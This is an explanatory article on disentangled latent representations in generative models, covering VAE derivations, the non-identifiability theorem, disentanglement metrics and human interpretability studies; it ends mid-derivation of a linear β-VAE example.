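# Disentangled latent representations in deep generative models: interpretability, control and the cost in performance

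## Why are the latent variables of a generative model usually hard to interpret?

A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs of faces, how to produce new data of the same kind. Deep generative models do this with neural networks, and most of them produce their output from latent variables, which are internal numbers not observed in the data. To make a face, a typical model draws a list of random numbers and passes it through a network that turns it into an image. The list determines the hair, the lighting, the direction of the gaze and everything else in the picture, but changing one number usually changes several of these properties at once.

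Researchers call the properties along which data differ factors of variation. A representation is the set of latent values that stands for an image, and it is disentangled if each factor has its own latent variable, or its own subspace when one number can't describe the factor. Researchers on disentanglement try to train models that have such representations, or to find usable controls inside models that don't. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the usual hopes that disentangled representations would be interpretable and robust and would simplify later prediction tasks.

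A latent variable is interpretable if a person can name what it stands for and predict how the output will change when it changes. The common check is a latent traversal, which varies one latent variable across its range, holds the others fixed, and looks at the resulting images. Controllability is the ability to change one property of an output and leave the others alone. A model can be controllable without having interpretable variables. For example, an engineer may find a reliable direction for "smiling" in a model whose individual variables make no sense to anybody. Task performance covers faithful reconstructions, convincing samples and good results on downstream tasks (later tasks, such as classification, that take the representation as their input), preferably even for combinations of factors absent from the training data.

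### How a variational autoencoder learns its latent variables

Much of the research on disentanglement uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. In a VAE, each data point is modeled as generated in two steps. First, a vector of latent variables z is drawn from a simple distribution p(z), the prior. Then the data point x is drawn from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. The standard prior makes the latent variables independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A neural network called the decoder computes p(x|z) from z. For a black-and-white image, it outputs the probability that each pixel is white.

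Training should adjust the decoder until the model assigns high probability to the images in the training set. The probability of an image is an average over every z that could have produced it. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that when the decoder is a neural network, this average has no exact formula and no efficient estimator. Calculating the posterior, p(z|x), which describes how probable different values of z are for a given image, requires the same average, so it is intractable too.

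Kingma and Welling addressed this problem with a second network, the encoder, which takes an image and outputs an approximation q(z|x) to the posterior. In their main example, the approximation is also normal, with no correlations between latent variables, and the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each one. Researchers usually use the means as the image's representation.

Both networks train on one objective, and its derivation is short. The log-probability that the model assigns to an image always equals the sum of two quantities. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the encoder's approximation from the true posterior, a measure of how far one distribution is from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only if the two coincide. The other quantity is whatever is left over. Since the divergence cannot be negative, the leftover can never exceed the log-probability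 of the image, hence its name, the evidence lower bound. A computer can estimate it, which is the whole attraction. Raising it does two jobs at once, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* and the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) both point out: it pushes up the probability of the data, at least approximately, and it pulls the encoder's approximation towards the true posterior. Rearranged, the bound for an image x is

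L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where E is an average over values of z drawn from q(z|x).

The first part is the reconstruction term. To compute it, the model encodes the image, draws a code z, decodes it and scores how probable the original pixels are under the result. Drawing z directly would block the gradients that training needs, so the model combines the encoder's mean μ and standard deviation σ with fresh noise ε to give z = μ + σε, and the gradients flow through μ and σ. The second part is the KL term, which penalizes the approximate posterior for differing from the prior. The divergence in the derivation instead compared the approximate posterior with the true posterior.

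With normal distributions, the KL term can be calculated exactly, and each latent variable contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) to it. A variable that does not depend on the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1 and adds nothing. One that does, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for a given image, adds about 2.3. The objective therefore balances detail in the reconstruction against the amount of information needed for it, and neither term involves size, hue or any other property a person would name.

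Other families of generative model have latent variables too. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its decoder, called the generator, against a second network trained to distinguish generated data from real data. A normalizing flow is an invertible network, so each data point corresponds to exactly one latent vector and the model can compute the data point's probability exactly. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into data by removing a little noise at each of many steps.

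### A rotation that no amount of data can reveal

Imagine a data set in which every picture shows one disc on a plain background. The discs differ in size and in hue, which runs along a line from red to blue. Two independent standard normal latent variables produce them: z₁ sets the size and z₂ sets the hue. A model that found exactly these two variables would be perfectly disentangled. Now replace them by

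u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new variables u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are linear combinations of independent normal variables, zero covariance makes them independent. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normals, just as z₁ and z₂ were, and the prior is unchanged. Geometrically, the prior is a round cloud of points, which looks the same after the 45-degree turn and the flip of one axis used here.

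The decoder needs only a small extra first step, which computes z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and passes them to the old decoder. The new model then produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. But raising u₁ by 1 increases both size and hue by about 0.71, while raising u₂ by 1 increases size and decreases hue by the same amount. In a latent traversal, the discs grow and turn bluer along u₁, and grow and turn redder along u₂. Neither variable has a natural name, although the new model describes the data as well as the original.

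Rotating the latent variables by any angle, not just 45 degrees, gives another model with the same output. A 3-degree rotation would barely mix them. With ten latent variables, there are 45 independent planes in which they can be rotated without changing the prior. Unless something else favors the unmixed orientation, training is no more likely to reach it than any other.

Statisticians encountered this problem long before neural networks, in factor analysis, which explains a set of measurements as linear mixtures of a few hidden Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, review the history and give a counting argument for why the factors cannot be unique. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, and n measured variables have only about n²/2 separate covariances. The matrix that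 mixes n factors into n measurements has n² entries, so there are more unknowns than equations.

A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate a non-identifiable model with a simulated coin. The program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish a simulator with μ = 1 and σ = 1 from one with μ = 5 and σ = 5. For latent variables, researchers normally relax the definition to allow harmless changes, such as reordering the variables or changing the units in which one of them measures size. A rotation is not harmless, because it destroys the correspondence between one variable and one property.

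### The impossibility theorem

Replacing the Gaussian prior would not be enough to make the latent variables interpretable, because the nonlinear decoder of a deep generative model can undo far more than a rotation. If z₁ and z₂ were uniform, their joint distribution would be a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would produce a diamond, so the rotation would be detectable. With linear mixtures, non-Gaussian sources can be recovered. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent hidden sources up to order, sign and scale, provided that at most one source is Gaussian.

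Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, made this precise. Their Theorem 1 concerns a vector z of two or more latent variables whose prior is factorized, meaning that its density is a product of one density per variable, of whatever shape. For any such prior there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the range of z onto itself, with two properties:

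- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- The Jacobian of f, the matrix of partial derivatives showing how each output changes when each input moves slightly, has no zero entries at almost any point.

The second property means complete entanglement. Move any one of the original variables, and every one of the new variables changes.

The proof uses the rotation again. It first replaces each latent variable, whatever its distribution, with its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables. It then converts each percentile into the matching value on a standard normal curve, which gives independent standard normals. An orthogonal matrix with no zero entries rotates or reflects these variables, and they remain independent standard normals by the argument about the round cloud. The last steps convert the new values back to percentiles, and the percentiles back to the original distributions.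 Every step except the rotation treats each variable separately, so those steps can neither mix the variables nor undo the mixing. Locatello and colleagues also give a continuous family of suitable matrices, so the theorem yields infinitely many maps.

Suppose size and hue are independent and uniform, and a disc is at the 84th percentile of size and the 50th percentile of hue. These percentiles correspond to 1 and 0 on the normal scale. Mixing them as in the earlier example gives 0.71 and 0.71, so both new variables are at about the 76th percentile. If only the hue changes, to the 84th percentile, the normal values become 1 and 1 and the mixture becomes 1.41 and 0, which puts the new variables at about the 92nd and 50th percentiles. Changing only the hue has therefore changed both new variables, even though across the whole data set they are uniform and independent, exactly like size and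 hue.

Suppose a method, given only unlabeled images, finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. A second model, with latent variables f(z), has the same prior and produces the same distribution of images, but the representation is completely entangled with respect to f(z). Because the images are the same in both cases, the method returns the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one. In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues add that infinite data would not help. By contrast, when learning from labels, even a simple nearest-neighbor classifier converges on the right answer as examples accumulate.

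### Older versions of the result

Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, had already shown that nonlinear ICA, the problem of recovering independent sources from a nonlinear mixture, always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. They also gave a first example of how restricting the mixing function, which corresponds to the decoder in a generative model, can limit this ambiguity. For two variables, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles and some further assumptions hold.

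Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the negative half back further, to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. People's height and weight, for example, are dependent. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the new variable is uniform at every height and therefore independent of height. Height and this percentile are then a pair of independent components from which we can recover the data exactly. But weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight form another such pair, as does any smooth blend of height and weight together with the matching percentile. Independence alone therefore doesn't single out one pair. The shape of the prior doesn't help either, because we can stretch each axis separately to give it any distribution.

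Hyvärinen and colleagues consider the 1999 result a slight generalization of Darmois and the 2019 theorem a slight variation. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the similar results in ICA and in the literature on causality, and say their main novelty is the explicit construction of two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other. This construction starts with the true latent variables and scrambles all of them, a modest difference from Darmois's method, which starts with the data and can leave one chosen variable unchanged.

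The theorem probably mattered more because of the models it applied to. By 2019 several VAE variants were meant to produce disentangled representations, and Locatello and colleagues observed that they all pushed the latent variables, taken over the whole data set, towards statistical independence. Darmois's construction and Theorem 1 show that this property is insufficient. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) attributes the earlier models' lack of identifiability to their prior, which does not condition the latent variables on anything observed, such as a class label or a time. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that VAEs and GANs also mostly use Gaussian latent variables, which brings back the old factor-rotation problem on top of the nonlinear one.

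### What the theorem rules out and what it leaves open

Theorem 1 implies that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation for every process that might have generated the data if it uses only unlabeled data and assumes only that the latent variables are independent. This remains true with a larger data set, a bigger network, or another factorized prior in place of a Gaussian. Without further assumptions, no score computed from the images alone can establish that a representation has found the true factors.

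The theorem covers only factorized priors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for others. Dropping the independence assumption without replacing it would hardly help. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) explain in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that if the factors may depend on each other in any way, an unrestricted model of that dependence can account for any mixing the decoder undoes, which increases the number of equivalent descriptions.

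The entangled variables u₁ and u₂ retain all the information in z₁ and z₂. Because the map f is one-to-one, they jointly determine a disc's size and hue just as exactly, and a flexible enough classifier could recover either property from them. The samples and best possible reconstructions are also the same with either pair of variables. An entangled representation can therefore be very hard to interpret and still perform well, which is one reason why training a model to perform well does not by itself make it interpretable.

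The theorem does not determine what a particular model will learn from particular data. Locatello and colleagues say that learning disentangled representations without labels may still work in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They argue that this requires an inductive bias, which is anything in the model, objective or training that favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The bias must lead training to a specific set of solutions out of the infinitely many, and it must suit the data, so that the favored solution matches the process that generated the data.

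An example from Simon and colleagues shows why a bias in the method is not enough without assumptions about the data. The position of a ball on a field can be written as distances along two sides, x and y, or as a distance r and an angle θ from some point. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, x and y are independent while r and θ are not, so a preference for independent variables favors x and y. If the field is instead a circle, and r and θ are measured from its center, then r and θ are the independent pair and the same preference favors them. The example understates the problem because it compares only two coordinate systems. By Theorem 1, infinitely many curved coordinate systems on the rectangle are as independent as x and y. Simon and colleagues do not rely on independence themselves. They prefer coordinates in which every combination of values can occur,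 and they prove that factors are identifiable without labels if, among other conditions, the factors' effects on the data are orthogonal.

Biases can also be unintentional. The rotated disc model gives the data the same probability as the original, but a VAE trains on a lower bound on the log of that probability, and the encoder's approximate posterior usually has no correlations between variables. Some rotations suit that restriction better than others, so the two models can differ on the bound.

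Hyvärinen and colleagues point to another way to recover the true sources, which relies on structure in the data. Darmois's construction treats each data point as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, but the frames of a video depend on one another. If the sources are independent of each other across every time lag as well as within each frame, a candidate solution must satisfy many more conditions. If the sources also vary over time in suitable ways, only the true sources satisfy these conditions, up to harmless changes. An observed variable that shifts the distribution of the sources, such as the country or patient a measurement comes from, can similarly rule out false solutions.

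Restrictions on the decoder are harder to get right, because one that is too strict leaves nothing worth learning. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that a map between spaces of equal dimension whose Jacobian is an orthogonal matrix everywhere can only rotate, reflect and shift the space, which rules out any nonlinearity. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) studies a more useful class, piecewise affine decoders, which divide the latent space into regions and apply a linear map plus a shift within each one. Networks built from the common ReLU unit are piecewise affine. The prior is a mixture of several Gaussians with different centers or shapes, and the central assumption is that no linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, maps the mixture onto itself. Several unequal Gaussians in general position satisfy this assumption, but a single round Gaussian does not, because every rotation about its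 center maps it onto itself.

Under this and some further conditions on how the regions meet, Wu proves that unlabeled data determine the decoder and the latent distribution up to one overall linear map and shift. If the latent variables are also independent within each cloud, and the clouds differ enough in shape, they are determined up to reordering, rescaling and shifting, which are harmless. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns arbitrary decoders. The guarantee applies when the data distribution is known exactly and came from a process of the assumed kind, and nothing guarantees that photographs come from such a process. Wu notes that when such conditions fail, two training runs on the same data can produce entirely different mechanisms. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more for disentanglement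 than the choice of method.

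## How is disentanglement measured, and do the scores track what people can understand?

The common scores for disentanglement compare a model's latent variables with a known list of the factors behind each image. They don't all measure the same thing, because "disentangled" covers several properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

A representation is modular if each latent variable carries information about only one factor. It is compact, or complete, if each factor has its own latent variable that holds all the information about it. It is informative if a predictor can recover the factors from the representation as a whole, and some researchers call it explicit if a simple predictor, such as a linear one, can do so.

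If the hue of the discs in the earlier example runs round a color wheel, a model might use one latent variable for size and two for hue, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the wheel. That representation is modular but not compact. If one variable encoded every combination of size and hue, and the rest did nothing, the representation would be compact but not modular. The 45-degree mixture of size and hue is neither modular nor compact, though it is fully informative. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* that a model with more active latent variables than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, because if every variable carries one factor, at least two variables must carry the same one. They give priority to modularity.

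### Scores that hold one factor fixed

The β-VAE score, which came with the training method of that name, requires control over the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, implemented it as follows:

1. Pick a factor at random, such as size, and a random value for it.
2. Draw 64 pairs of images that all have this value, and let the other factors vary freely.
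3. Encode the images. For each latent variable, take the absolute difference between the two images in a pair, and average it over the 64 pairs.
4. Repeat many times, and train a linear classifier to predict from these averages which factor step 1 picked.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on new examples. If one latent variable encodes only size, its average difference is near zero whenever size is the fixed factor, which makes that factor easy to predict.

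The FactorVAE score uses a simpler classifier. It again fixes one factor in a batch of 64 images, but then computes each latent variable's variance within the batch and divides it by that variable's variance over the whole data set. The variable with the smallest result gets one vote for the fixed factor. After many batches, each variable is matched to the factor for which it has the most votes, and the score is the accuracy of predicting the fixed factor from these matches. Variables that barely vary over the whole data set are excluded.

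A moderate rotation of the original disc example does not lower either score. Suppose a 30-degree rotation gives the latent variables u₁ = 0.87 × size + 0.5 × hue and u₂ = −0.5 × size + 0.87 × hue. When size is fixed and only hue varies, u₁ always moves less than u₂. When hue is fixed, u₂ always moves less. Both classifiers therefore identify the fixed factor every time, and both scores are perfect, even though each latent variable changes both properties. The scores drop to the level of guessing only at 45 degrees, where u₁ and u₂ vary equally.

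### Scores computed from labeled images

Other scores need only images labelled with their factors, not control over the factors themselves. Each starts with a table with a row for every factor and a column for every latent variable. The entries show how strongly each factor is related to each variable, and the score summarizes them in one number.

For the mutual information gap (MIG), the entries are mutual information. The entropy H(v) of a factor v is the uncertainty about its value, in bits, and the mutual information I(z; v) is the number of bits of that uncertainty that disappear once the value of the latent variable z is known. MIG takes the two latent variables that share the most information with each factor and averages the normalized difference over the K factors:

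MIG = (1/K) Σ [I(best z; v) − I(second-best z; v)] / H(v)

Suppose factor A has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, and it shares 1.6 bits of information with one latent variable and 0.4 bits with another. Its gap is (1.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6. Factor B has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit, and it shares 0.5 bits with each variable, so its gap is 0. MIG is the average of the two gaps, 0.3.

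Unlike the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, MIG falls sharply for the 30-degree rotation. Size shares 1 bit of information with u₁ and about 0.2 bits with u₂. A latent variable that carried only size would share all of size's entropy, which is over 3 bits if one sorts the values into 20 bins, as Locatello and colleagues do. MIG is then about 0.2 instead of 1.

MIG has a different weakness, because it measures compactness. If one latent variable has eight values that encode A and B together, and the other is noise, the gaps for A and B are 2/2 and 1/1, so MIG is a perfect 1 even though the only useful variable mixes both factors.

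The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score works like MIG but replaces mutual information with prediction. For each factor, it fits a separate predictor to each latent variable and takes the difference in performance between the best and second-best predictors. The score is the average of these differences over all factors. The predictor is a linear regression for continuous factors and a classifier for discrete ones. Like MIG, SAP measures compactness.

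DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which it scores separately. It trains one predictor per factor on all the latent variables together, usually with decision trees, and measures each variable's importance for each factor. For disentanglement, it converts each variable's importances into proportions and subtracts their entropy from 1. With two factors, a variable that is important for only one scores 1, a variable with an even split scores 0, and one with a 90:10 split scores about 0.53. The overall disentanglement score is the average over variables, weighted by their share of the total importance. Completeness uses the same calculation on each factor's importances across the variables, giving one value per factor. Informativeness is how well the predictors perform.

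Hsu and colleagues proposed InfoMEC to measure modularity, explicitness and compactness without decision trees. Its table holds the mutual information divided by the factor's entropy, so every entry lies between 0 and 1. For each latent variable, InfoM (the modularity part) divides the largest entry in the column by the column's sum, averages the ratios, and rescales the average so that an even split gives 0:

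InfoM = (average ratio − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

InfoC, for compactness, does the same with rows, using the number of latent variables in place of K. In the toy case, the entries are 0.8 and 0.2 for A and 0.5 and 0.5 for B. The column ratios are 0.8/1.3 and 0.5/0.7, which average 0.665, so InfoM is 0.33. The row ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.65, so InfoC is 0.30. InfoE, for explicitness, is the share of the uncertainty about each factor that a linear predictor removes using all the latent variables. For a continuous factor, this is the R² of a regression.

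Hsu and colleagues also changed how they estimate mutual information. The usual approach is to sort a continuous latent variable into bins, but when they varied the binning on three trained models, the scores changed drastically. They instead use an estimator based on distances between neighboring data points, which gave nearly the same scores at every setting they tried. DCI was very sensitive to the depth of its decision trees. A metric based on symmetry differs more from all of these because it concerns how transformations of the data act on the representation.

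### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues used six VAE-based methods to train more than 14,000 models on eight data sets, then compared how the scores ranked the models. Most of the scores correlated strongly on dSprites, a set of black-and-white images of simple shapes, and on two variants with colored shapes or a textured background. The correlations were mild on the other data sets. The main exception was the modularity score, which correlated weakly or inconsistently with the others.

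The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed most strongly, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement. The second result is unexpected because MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity. SAP is meant to measure the same thing as MIG, but agreed with it less. Locatello and colleagues traced this to the tables of statistics used to compute the scores. When they computed MIG, SAP and DCI completeness from the same table, the three agreed closely, and DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. When they kept the formula but changed how they filled in the table, the ranking of models often changed. So two published scores may differ mainly because of the statistics used to compute them, rather than the properties they are meant to measure.

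MIG and DCI disentanglement rank two of Locatello and colleagues' models in opposite orders, even though the models' latent traversals look about equally disentangled. Both models were trained on images of simple three-dimensional scenes. The first scores 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, while the second scores 0.33 and 0.94. The researchers add that the second may even look better, since in the first an object's shape changes along a latent variable that should not affect it.

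The disagreement also affects anyone who uses a score to choose a model. Locatello and colleagues picked the best method and settings by one score, retrained with a new random seed, and checked whether the result at least matched a randomly chosen model. On the same data set, the retrained model did so 82% of the time when judged by the score used to pick the method and settings, but only 62% of the time when judged by a different score.

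InfoMEC and DCI agree better, but not completely. Across the models that Hsu and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) reports both scores for five methods on four data sets. Averaged over the data sets, the same method ranks first for modularity on both scores. But the scores conflict on Falcor3D, a data set that shows a room under different lighting and camera positions. There, β-VAE has the highest InfoM (0.64) and the lowest DCI disentanglement (0.23), while VQ-VAE, an autoencoder with discrete codes, has the lowest InfoM (0.50) and the highest DCI disentanglement (0.63). Either method could therefore rank as the most disentangled of the five, depending on which score a paper reported.

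### How an entangled model can score well

The scores disagree with one another, and *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) describes two errors that affect most of them.

Most scores can mislead because they pair each factor with the latent variable most informative about it, even if that variable is already paired with another factor. Mahon and colleagues imagine a data set of blue and yellow squares and circles. One latent variable is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the rest, so it predicts both color and shape with 75% accuracy. A second variable is noise. If the second variable improves until it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the model is closer to having one variable for color and one for shape, yet MIG, SAP and DCI all go down. In a trained model, too, size and color were paired with the same latent variable.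 Mahon and colleagues instead give each factor its own variable, choosing the pairing that maximizes the total mutual information.

The other error comes from examining latent variables one at a time. Suppose an object is large exactly when two binary latent variables differ. Either variable alone shares 0 bits with size, but together they determine it. A model could therefore encode size in one latent variable and again in a combination of others that seem to represent something else, without any change in its MIG. Someone who changed only the first variable couldn't be sure that the decoder would change the object's size to match. DCI with decision trees can in principle detect such combinations, though Mahon and colleagues concede that their toy example doesn't establish what score DCI would give.

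Mahon and colleagues' two replacement metrics start from the corrected matching of factors to latent variables. Single-neuron classification is the accuracy of predicting a factor from its matched variable alone, corrected for guessing. Neuron knockout is the drop in a small neural network's accuracy when it must predict the factor without that variable. For β-VAE models trained on the 3D Shapes images, a network that used every latent variable predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy. Removing the matched variable lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points, and single-neuron classification was about 20%, so most of the information was spread over the representation. Mahon and colleagues note that this redundancy is useful, because a representation with one variable per factor loses everything about a factor if that variable fails.

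One comparison of metrics tested how well each one predicted a model's accuracy at classifying combinations of size and shape absent from its training data. Over three data sets, the correlation was 0.85 for single-neuron classification, 0.72 for neuron knockout, 0.57 for MIG, 0.49 for DCI and 0.31 for SAP. Nearly every model performed at chance on two of the data sets, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between data sets. On 3D Shapes alone, the gap was much smaller, with 0.85 for single-neuron classification and 0.80 for MIG. These correlations also don't show whether people can understand the representations, because a classifier can use patterns that no person would notice.

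### Testing the latent variables on people

All the scores above need labels for the true factors, and the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores also need a way to produce images with one factor fixed. Researchers therefore depend on artificial data. The 480,000 images in 3D Shapes cover every combination of ten floor colors, ten wall colors, ten object colors, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen camera angles. Nobody has a complete list of factors and their values for photographs of faces, and for medical records or cell measurements it may not be clear what the factors are. Labeling a small sample helps only partly, since Locatello and colleagues found the scores fairly stable with 10,000 labeled examples but much less so with 100.

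Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, took a more direct approach that needs no labels. In each question, a participant sees two outputs of a generative model, one of which is the target, and has a slider for each latent variable. Moving a slider immediately changes the other output, and a number shows how closely it matches the target. The participant tries to reach a 90% match on artificial data or 75% on handwritten digits, and may skip the question after 30 or 45 seconds. Ross and colleagues expected people who understood what the sliders did to solve more questions and solve them faster.

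They first tested the task on models whose interpretability they thought they knew, using the dSprites and Sinelines data sets. Sinelines consists of curves made by adding a sine wave to a straight line, and its factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each data set, they compared a "ground truth" model whose latent variables were the actual factors, an ordinary VAE, and a plain autoencoder, which has no KL term and which researchers generally expect to be hard to interpret. All the models had five latent variables.

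The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty did interactive reconstruction, fifteen per data set, and each worked with all three models. The table gives the average share of questions they solved and their difficulty rating from 1 to 7, next to the models' DCI and MIG scores.

| Data set | Model | DCI | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty |
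|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both data sets, people did better with the models that had higher scores. The differences between the autoencoder and the ground truth were highly significant, while those involving the VAE were only marginal. But Ross and colleagues compared only six models, two of which are perfect by construction, and they give no correlation coefficient. Their results support using the scores to distinguish a badly entangled model from a perfect one, but provide little evidence about the smaller differences that papers on new methods usually report.

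The two VAEs have the same DCI, 0.40, but people found the dSprites VAE nearly as hard to understand as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE nearly as easy as the ground truth. Interviews with students suggest why. The Sinelines VAE had separate sliders for slope and height, but the dSprites VAE mixed horizontal and vertical position across two sliders, much as the rotated disc model mixed size and hue. One participant found these two "moving the object in the diagonal way" and was confused, even though the sliders affected little else.

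The other 60 participants took a more conventional test. They saw an output and said whether one hidden latent variable was low, medium or high, using either latent traversals or sets of example images. This test did not reliably separate the models. On Sinelines, participants who used example images were right 81% of the time about the autoencoder and 65% about the ground truth. The interviews indicated that people were matching pictures by eye without working out what the variables meant. Some sensible factors were also hard to judge from still images, because a rotation close to 0 degrees, for example, looks the same as one close to 360. Researchers routinely present latent traversals as evidence of interpretability, so this result is a reason for caution.

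Ross and colleagues then used interactive reconstruction on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with no known list of factors and therefore no DCI or MIG scores. A further 105 online participants each worked with one model. With five latent variables, they solved 38% of the questions for the autoencoder, 40% for the VAE, 51% for InfoGAN (a GAN trained so that some latent variables are recoverable from its images), and 62% for β-TCVAE (a VAE that penalizes total correlation). They did best, at 73%, with a β-TCVAE also trained on digit labels and given a separate control for choosing the digit. With ten latent variables, scores fell to 35% for the autoencoder and 71% for the label-trained model. The true gap may be larger, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved no questions, and only 42% of participants remained for the ten-variable autoencoder, compared with 88% for the label-trained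 model.

A higher completion rate may not reflect better understanding, because participants could move one slider at a time and watch the agreement number. Several did so when the sliders made no sense to them. A model that can produce only a narrow range of images might also be easier to match by luck. Ross and colleagues reply that people did better with the label-trained model than with the plain β-TCVAE, even though the label-trained model reconstructed digits more accurately and so gave them a wider range of images to search.

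They also interviewed ten students who tried to name the sliders as they worked. On average, only a fifth of the students could name a given slider of the five-variable autoencoder. The students offered many names for the label-trained model's sliders and often agreed, with several independently choosing words for rotation or thickness, but none claimed to understand that model completely. Eight of the ten complained that the agreement number did not match how similar the images looked, so some of the failures may come from the similarity measure rather than the latent variables.

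Human studies of this kind from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and recent studies mostly address other questions. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 university students recreate six images of wild animals with each of two interfaces to StyleGAN2, an image generator. One interface had eight sliders for the directions that account for the most variation across the whole latent space. The other let users pick a region of the space and then choose from grids of images that varied along directions specific to that region. Li and colleagues report that the regional interface improved control and understanding, but both interfaces used the same generator, so the comparison does not test whether a more disentangled model is easier to understand. *CompSlider* (2025) tests which image-editing sliders users prefer, but a person can prefer a slider's results without being able to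 predict them. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) describes three studies with 21 to 23 participants each. In one, people chose between two lists of concepts offered as explanations of an image, but those concepts came from a model that represents images and text together, not from the latent variables of a generative model.

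## How does reweighting the training objective separate factors, and how reliably?

A simple way to push a VAE towards separate factors is to keep its networks as they are and change the weights in its training objective. The best-known example is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, derived it from a constrained problem: make the reconstruction term as large as possible while keeping the KL term below some limit ε. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers turns the limit into a penalty:

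F = E[log p(x|z)] − β (KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − ε)

Once β is fixed, the product βε is a constant that training cannot affect. Dropping it leaves the β-VAE objective, which is the ordinary VAE objective when β = 1:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The KL term limits how much information the latent variables can carry about an image. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) compares each latent variable to a noisy channel. The encoder sends a mean, noise blurs it, and the decoder can tell two images apart only if their means are far apart compared with the noise. Spreading out the means or shrinking the noise increases the KL term. Averaged over the data, that term is an upper bound on the information the latent variables carry, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

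β is then a price on information. Higgins and colleagues show that it equals the rate at which the best achievable reconstruction term improves as the limit ε is loosened. At β = 4, an extra nat in the latent variables is worthwhile only if it raises the log-probability of the image by at least 4 nats.

Higgins and colleagues proposed two hypotheses for why a larger weight on the KL term should separate the factors. First, the latent variables are independent under the prior, so matching it more closely should favor independent variables. Second, a tight limit on information should favor an efficient code. Theorem 1 shows that the first hypothesis cannot be enough, since infinitely many entangled representations have latent variables that are just as independent. The second is easier to examine in a model small enough to solve by hand.

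### Three directions and a threshold

Suppose the data vary along three perpendicular directions, with variances 10, 4 and 1.5. The encoder and decoder are linear, there is one latent variable per direction, and the decoder assumes pixel noise with a fixed variance σ² = 1. Take one direction with variance λ. The encoder multiplies the data value x by a to get the mean and adds noise of variance s², and the decoder multiplies the result by w. Apart from constants, the average objective for this direction is

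−[(1 − wa)²λ + w²s²]/(2σ²) − (β/2)(a²λ + s² − 1 − log s²)

Setting the derivatives with respect to a, s² and w to zero gives

w² = λ − βσ², s² = βσ²/λ and wa = 1 − βσ²/λ

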